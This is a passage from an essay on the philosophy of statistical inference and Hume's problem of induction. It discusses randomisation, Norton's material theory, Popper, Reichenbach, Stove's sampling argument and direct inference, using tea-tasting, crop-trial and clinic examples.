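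Mayo and Cox's disagreement with Romeijn about the word "inductive" is largely verbal. Both sides can accept that five right answers entail nothing about the sixth, and that five right answers together with a prior and a model entail a probability that the sixth will be right. They differ over whether to call the model a premise or part of the background. Gelman and Shalizi's "not very inductive at all" is also compatible with Mayo and Cox's position, if it refers to calculating error rates and Mayo and Cox are describing the further step of drawing a conclusion about a hypothesis.

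The claim that the two schools are equally inductive is only partly right. Both need assumptions to show that their procedures are reliable. But Neyman-Pearson statisticians deduce an error rate without using any observations, whereas Bayesians deduce a posterior from premises that include the student's answers. Bayesians can therefore deduce a probability for the hypothesis about this student, but only if they assume a prior.

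For the student picked at random from the 1,000, the severity was 0.97 and the posterior probability of skill was 7%. Someone deciding what to believe about her has to choose between these numbers, and agreeing about words would not settle that choice either.

There is also a real dispute about whether science can do without ampliative inference. Gelman and Shalizi think that Popper's rejection of induction is "pretty much right". They endorse Sander Greenland's paraphrase of it, that every argument from repeated observations also involves a hypothesis that predicts both those observations and the unobserved cases. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, replies that science is "ineliminably an inductive enterprise". Greenland's description fits the tea experiment, where the hypothesis is that the student's chance is the same on every cup. But the results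 from the five cups she has tasted do not entail that hypothesis, so an experimenter who adopts it because of them has already made an ampliative inference.

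## Whether the assumptions can be justified

An experimenter can deduce the probability that the student will get a sixth cup right, but only from a model that links that cup to the first five. Hume would ask what supports the model. In some experiments the reply is straightforward, because the experimenter has made one of the assumptions true.

### Tossing a coin

For example, when coin tosses settle the order of pouring, each of the 32 possible orders has the same probability, and only one agrees with all five of the student's answers. If she cannot tell the cups apart, her chance of a perfect score is therefore 1/32. This calculation requires an assumption about the coin but none about how she chooses her answers.

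Random assignment serves the same purpose in experiments on crops and patients. *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (Campbell and Franklin, 2004) describes Fisher's design for comparing two varieties of a crop. Fisher divided the field into pairs of plots and used a randomising device to assign the two varieties within each pair. Sowing one variety in each half of the field would be a mistake, because one half may be more fertile.

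Suppose that in six pairs, variety A outgrows variety B by 5, 3, 4, −1, 6 and 2 kilograms, a total lead of 19. If the choice of seed makes no difference, every plot would have yielded the same with either variety, and each of these differences would have had the opposite sign if the coin toss assigning the varieties in that pair had gone the other way. The six tosses have 64 equally likely results. Only two of them give A a lead of 19 kilograms or more, the actual result and the one in which A also wins the fourth pair. The P-value is therefore 2/64, or 3.1%. This calculation does not require yields to follow a normal distribution or neighbouring plots to be independent, and the soil can vary in any way.

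But tossing a coin justifies less than experimenters usually want. It fixes the error rate for a student who is guessing, but the five-cup test's power of 24% still depends on a skilled student having a constant 3/4 chance of identifying each cup correctly, which a coin toss can't ensure. It also can't show which part of a treatment made the difference. If variety A comes in red packets and variety B in blue ones, assigning plots by coin toss does not separate the effect of the seed from that of the packet. Campbell and Franklin note that nobody worries about packets, because experience suggests that their colour has no effect on growth. The same problem arises when a student can see the colour of the tea, and there experience gives less reason to dismiss the effect of colour.

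Most experiments also have no random sample. Random sampling supports conclusions about the population sampled, but random assignment alone supports conclusions only about the plots or patients in the experiment. Suppose variety A grows better than B in wet summers and worse in dry ones. A trial in a wet summer can find, with a correct error rate, that A did better. A farmer who relies on that result may still lose money in a drought the next year, since no design can randomly sample future summers.

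The coin may also be biased. If it lands "milk first" six times in ten, a student who cannot taste the difference but always says "milk first" will get all five cups right 7.8% of the time instead of 3.1%. The experimenter can remove this bias by tossing twice for each cup, pouring the milk first on heads then tails, pouring the tea first on tails then heads, and starting again if the two tosses match. The two orders then have the same probability whatever the bias. This still assumes that the bias stays constant and that the tosses are independent.

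Randomisation therefore only replaces an inductive assumption about the student with one about the coin. The replacement is still worthwhile, because people know far more about coins than about a stranger's palate, and a biased coin does harm only if its bias happens to match the student's habits. What they know about coins also comes from experience, so it gives a reason to prefer one inductive assumption to another but does not answer Hume's objection to induction.

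### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that every induction is licensed by facts about its subject matter. The physical probabilities of a randomising device are one example of such facts, so on this theory an induction that rests on facts about a coin is not inferior to any other. Norton's main example is a pair of inferences. A chemist finds that a few pieces of bismuth, a metallic element, melt at 271°C and concludes that all bismuth does. Someone else finds that a few pieces of wax melt at 91°C and concludes that all wax does.

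The two inferences have the same form, but chemistry books rely on inferences like the first, and the second is weak. Norton explains the difference by the fact that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. This fact does not make the first inference deductive, because there are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.

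Norton argues that no general rule could separate the two cases. We might restrict the rule "some A's are B's, so all A's are B's" to uniform kinds of thing. If "uniform" means only that the rule works for those kinds, the restriction is empty. If it refers to elements and hydrocarbons, the rule is no longer general. Bertrand Russell's general postulates for induction included a denial of action at a distance, and Norton objects that induction would then be impossible in any universe that had action at a distance.

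Otsuka compares statistical models, which are families of distributions, to natural kinds such as metals. A chemist who has identified a reagent can predict how it will react, and a statistician who has classified a series of trials as coin-like can predict how the frequencies will behave. On Norton's theory, the fact that the trials are of that kind licenses the prediction. Facts about the clinic's analyser, such as whether one sample leaves traces that affect the next, would license the clinic's interval.

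Norton thinks this dissolves Hume's problem. The problem arises when someone tries to justify a universal rule of induction and has to use either the same rule, which is circular, or another rule that also needs justifying. If there are no universal rules, there is no such rule to justify.

### Where the licensing facts come from

Critics replied that the regress returns in another form. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton quotes versions of this objection that John Worrall and Tom Kelly published in 2010.

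1. A fact can license an induction only if it is true, so we need grounds for believing that elements are generally uniform.
2. Those grounds are inductive, so they need a licensing fact too, and we need grounds for believing that.
3. If we trace this back far enough, we reach a time before anyone had learned anything by induction. People then knew only particular observations and whatever follows from them deductively.
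4. Nothing in that stock of knowledge is general enough to license a first induction.
5. So nobody could ever have started.

Norton replies that investigators can start by adopting a general hypothesis provisionally, use it to draw conclusions from their observations, and look for support for it later. If they find none, they have to give up the conclusions too. Norton adds that the support need not come from more general facts or from facts closer to observation. In a mature science, facts at different levels of generality support one another.

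Norton's example is the conservation of energy. In a popular lecture in Karlsruhe in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric batteries, and found that whenever one kind of capacity for work disappeared, another replaced it. Each case relied on earlier experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Later, Einstein's equation E = mc² connected the conservation of energy with the conservation of mass, so evidence for either became evidence for the other.

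That last relation is circular, and Norton accepts that science contains many circles. He holds that a circle does harm only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the matter undetermined. Wesley Salmon's crystal gazer, who looks into a crystal ball to learn whether crystal gazing is reliable, is in a harmful circle, because any number of silly methods could be defended in the same way. By contrast, the evidence for conservation of energy could have conflicted at many points, since the work on heat could have disagreed with the work on electricity.

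The reply deals well with the question of how induction could start, but it is less successful against a sceptic who accepts all the evidence and proposes a different web, in which energy is conserved only until midnight. Every experiment so far fits that web too. Norton can say that no known fact licenses expecting a change at midnight. But the facts that license expecting no change got their support from past observations with the help of hypotheses that already covered the future. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose view Norton describes as close to his own, held that observations support a hypothesis only relative to a background theory. He concluded that Hume's sceptical thesis survives even though Hume's argument for it fails.

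There is also a dispute about whether a fact must be known to license an induction. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, finds two theories in the 2003 paper, one in which a fact licenses the induction whether or not anybody knows it, and another in which the scientist has to know the fact. Kelly had argued that if unknown facts are enough, a defender of universal rules can likewise say that induction is justified as long as we live in a world where it works. If the scientist must know the fact, the regress applies. Norton answers that the theory is about logical relations between propositions, and that what a person is entitled to believe is a separate question.

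The distinction is sound, but the clinic cannot ignore the second question. If the readings are independent, its interval has 95% coverage whether anybody knows this or not. But before relying on the interval, the clinic wants some reason to think the readings are independent. Norton's theory helps by directing it to evidence about how the analyser works, rather than to a general principle that nature is uniform.

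### Acting on a conjecture

Karl Popper drew a more drastic conclusion from the regress, that science does not need a principle of induction. In *Logik der Forschung* (1935), he argued that such a principle is not a truth of logic, so we would have to learn it from experience. That would take a second principle of a higher order, which would need a third, and so on without end. Popper held that science can do without the principle because scientists do not infer theories from observations. They propose theories as conjectures, deduce predictions, and give up the theories whose predictions fail.

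On this view, the experimenter needs no justification for assuming that the student's answers are independent with a constant chance. The assumption is a guess that the experimenter must be willing to test. This attitude suits model checking better than some alternatives do. Gelman and Shalizi mention in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that they have more than once met Bayesians who saw no point in checking a model because they considered it subjective by definition.

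The difficulty arises when someone has to act on an assumption. Suppose the clinic has tested its assumption of independent readings on 10,000 readings, found nothing wrong, and must now decide whether to trust its intervals for new patients. According to Popper, knowing that a theory has survived severe tests tells us only about its past performance and implies nothing about its future. Salmon objected that this leaves no reason to prefer a well-tested theory for making predictions. Treating past success as a sign that the theory will keep working would bring back the induction Popper rejected, but without that inference the clinic has no more reason to rely on its tested assumption than on an untested one.

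Popper replied that we have no reason to rely on any theory, in the sense of trusting it to succeed, but that we have to choose, and he thought nothing could be more rational than choosing the theory that has best stood up to criticism. This reply has some force, since the critic has not offered a better choice, but it does not settle the matter, because the same tests are compatible with the rival conjecture that the readings are independent up to Sunday night and correlated from Monday. A Popperian may reject this conjecture as an arbitrary addition that explains nothing. That is a good reason to find it uninteresting, but it does not show that the conjecture is false for the clinic's Monday patients. Popper later admitted that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in his position, because he assumed that reality is somewhat like what science describes.

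Hans Reichenbach gave a different reason for acting on induction. Suppose we keep estimating the student's long-run proportion of right answers by the proportion so far. If there is a long-run proportion, the estimates will eventually come as close to it as we like. If there is none, no method will find one. So we lose nothing by estimating this way. Norton considers this the best of the established solutions, though he compares those who rely on it to a drowning man clutching at straws. The method that reports 1/2 for the first million cups would also eventually come as close as we like to the long-run proportion, so Reichenbach's argument gives no guidance about the next cup, or about Monday.

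### Most samples resemble their population

The philosopher Donald Williams made a much stronger claim in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), that inductive conclusions are probably true and that we can know this without assuming anything about nature. David Stove improved the argument in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). The argument starts from arithmetic that Neyman would have accepted.

If half of a population of 100,000 people have some trait, the possible samples of 1,000 people contain an average of 500 with the trait, with a standard deviation of just under 16. A margin of 30 either way is nearly two standard deviations, so about 95% of the samples have between 47% and 53% with the trait. I will say that a sample matches its population if the two percentages are within three points of each other. Matches are least common when the population is evenly divided, and if only 10% have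 the trait, about 99.9% of the samples match. The size of the population hardly matters, but the size of the sample does, since only about 52% of samples of 100 match when the population is evenly divided.

Suppose 60% of a sample of 1,000 have the trait. We do not know the percentage in the population, but the arithmetic holds for every possible value.

1. Whatever the percentage in the population, at least about 95% of its samples of 1,000 match it.
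2. This is one of those samples.
3. So, with a probability of about 95%, this sample matches its population.
4. In this sample, 60% have the trait.
5. So, with a probability of about 95%, between 57% and 63% of the population have it.

The third step is not a deduction. Williams compared it to drawing a ball from a barrel in which 99 of the 100 balls are red, where it is reasonable to be 99% confident of getting a red one. According to *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, the strategy is appealing because it seems to exploit a gap in Hume's argument. Hume considered arguments from pure reason to a certain conclusion and arguments from experience to a probable one, but not arguments from pure reason to a probable conclusion.

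### How the sample was drawn

Critics objected at once that the third step needs a further premise about how we obtained this sample. Marcus Giaquinto, who reviewed Stove's book, imagined that many ravens are not black but live in remote places where people seldom see them. Most large samples of ravens would still match the population, but the samples people actually collect would not. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction*, concludes that Stove's proof relies crucially on an unstated assumption about randomness, and that Hume's thesis survives once that assumption is stated.

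*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives a simpler example. An urn contains 999 white balls and one black ball, and a partition separates the black one from the rest. You know you are about to draw from the compartment with the black ball. It is still true that 99.9% of the balls in the urn are white and that your ball will come from the urn, but you would be foolish to be 99.9% confident of drawing a white one.

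Campbell and Franklin, who defend Williams and Stove, reply that here you have a reason to expect an unusual draw. They claim only that a sample probably matches the population if we have no reason to think otherwise. Suppose we always take ball number 85 from the barrel of 100. This is not random, since we would get the same ball every time. Yet if we know nothing special about number 85, it seems right to be 99% confident that it is red. Williams called the demand for proof that a sample is unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory", since we could meet it only by already knowing the population.

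Campbell and Franklin add that critics who trust random samples use the same form of argument. They reason that most samples drawn at random match and that this sample was drawn at random, so it probably matches. Removing "drawn at random" doesn't change the form of the argument, but it does change what the 95% describes. When the draw is random, 95% is the chance that the device will produce a matching sample, but otherwise it is only the proportion of matches among all possible samples, most of which nobody could ever have collected.

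The difference is greatest when the conclusion concerns the future. Indurkhya insisted that an inference about ravens from 8000 BC to AD 12,000 would need a sample spread across the whole period, which nobody can get. A second example in the essay on Stove shows that this goes too far. Somebody fills a tube with 100 white balls, picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and paints the ball in that position black. We can take only the ball at the near end, but it is white with probability 99%, because the black ball's position was chosen at random. In the same way, a sample from the past could be a fair guide to the future if some random process had distributed the exceptions over time, but nobody knows whether one did.

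The essay proves that the argument requires the assumption that our sample is as likely to be any given matching sample as any given non-matching one. The obvious support for this assumption is the principle of indifference, but we can apply that principle in more than one way, as the even spreads of credence over θ and θ² showed. Suppose a visitor to a distant planet collects a large sample of its birds and wonders whether a demon has arranged for the sample to be misleading. If the visitor has no evidence either way and gives the demon a probability of 1/2, the probability that the sample matches falls to at most 1/2. A defender can call the demon far-fetched, but then the visitor is relying on that judgement as well as on the principle of indifference.

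If we think every possible sample is equally likely to be the one we see, whatever the make-up of the population, we are judging the population's members exchangeable. An experimenter who draws sealed envelopes at random makes the samples equally likely. But for the cups the student has not yet tasted, exchangeability is the inductive assumption that Williams and Stove hoped to do without.

Even with that premise, step 5 does not follow. Suppose someone gives equal probability to every way the trait could be distributed among the 100,000 people. They judge the people exchangeable, and before seeing the sample they agree that it has about a 95% probability of matching. But if they then see that 60% of the sample have the trait, they still expect about half of the other 99,000 to have it, so they are practically certain that this sample does not match. The 95% was the probability before anyone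 looked, much like the coverage of Neyman's interval. It still applies once the percentage is known only if the percentage is irrelevant to whether the sample matches, and for this person it is almost decisive. Stove's defenders can call such credences unreasonable, but they would then have to justify a prior.

Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, examined the argument and several other attempts to answer Hume with probability theory, and concluded that all fail. Some philosophers nevertheless want to keep the step from a frequency to a single case, which they call direct inference. Peden (2019), in *Direct Inference in the Material Theory of Induction*, proposes adding it to Norton's theory. Norton fears that this would create more problems than it solves.

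Williamson (2022) gives some reason for caution in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, which shows that a natural rule for direct inference conflicts with the ordinary treatment of credences. The rule is to use the frequency in the narrowest group that you know a person belongs to and have a figure for. Suppose that Cheesewright is 21, that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do.

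1. Knowing only this, you should have a credence of 0.17 that he will develop a cough.
2. If you learn that he has tuberculosis, your credence should be 0.97.
3. If you learn that he does not, it should still be 0.17, because you have no figure for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis.
4. Let s be your present credence that he has tuberculosis. By the probability axioms, 0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s), which is true only if s is 0.

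So the rule requires you to be certain that Cheesewright does not have tuberculosis, although you know nothing about whether he has it. The natural repair is to make the third figure slightly lower than 0.17. To work out how much lower, you would need to estimate how common tuberculosis is among people of his age, and without data on that, your estimate is a prior. Williamson prefers to give up the assumption that credences given some evidence are always conditional probabilities, and defends a version of Bayesianism without it.

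Williamson also regards the justification of induction as a largely academic problem, because nobody refuses to make inductive inferences. On this view, the more pressing problem is knowing which ones to make. The clinic's staff face that problem on Monday morning. They will use past experience to treat the new patients in any case, but they need to decide whether that experience supports an interval of 5.9 milligrams either side of the average or a wider one.
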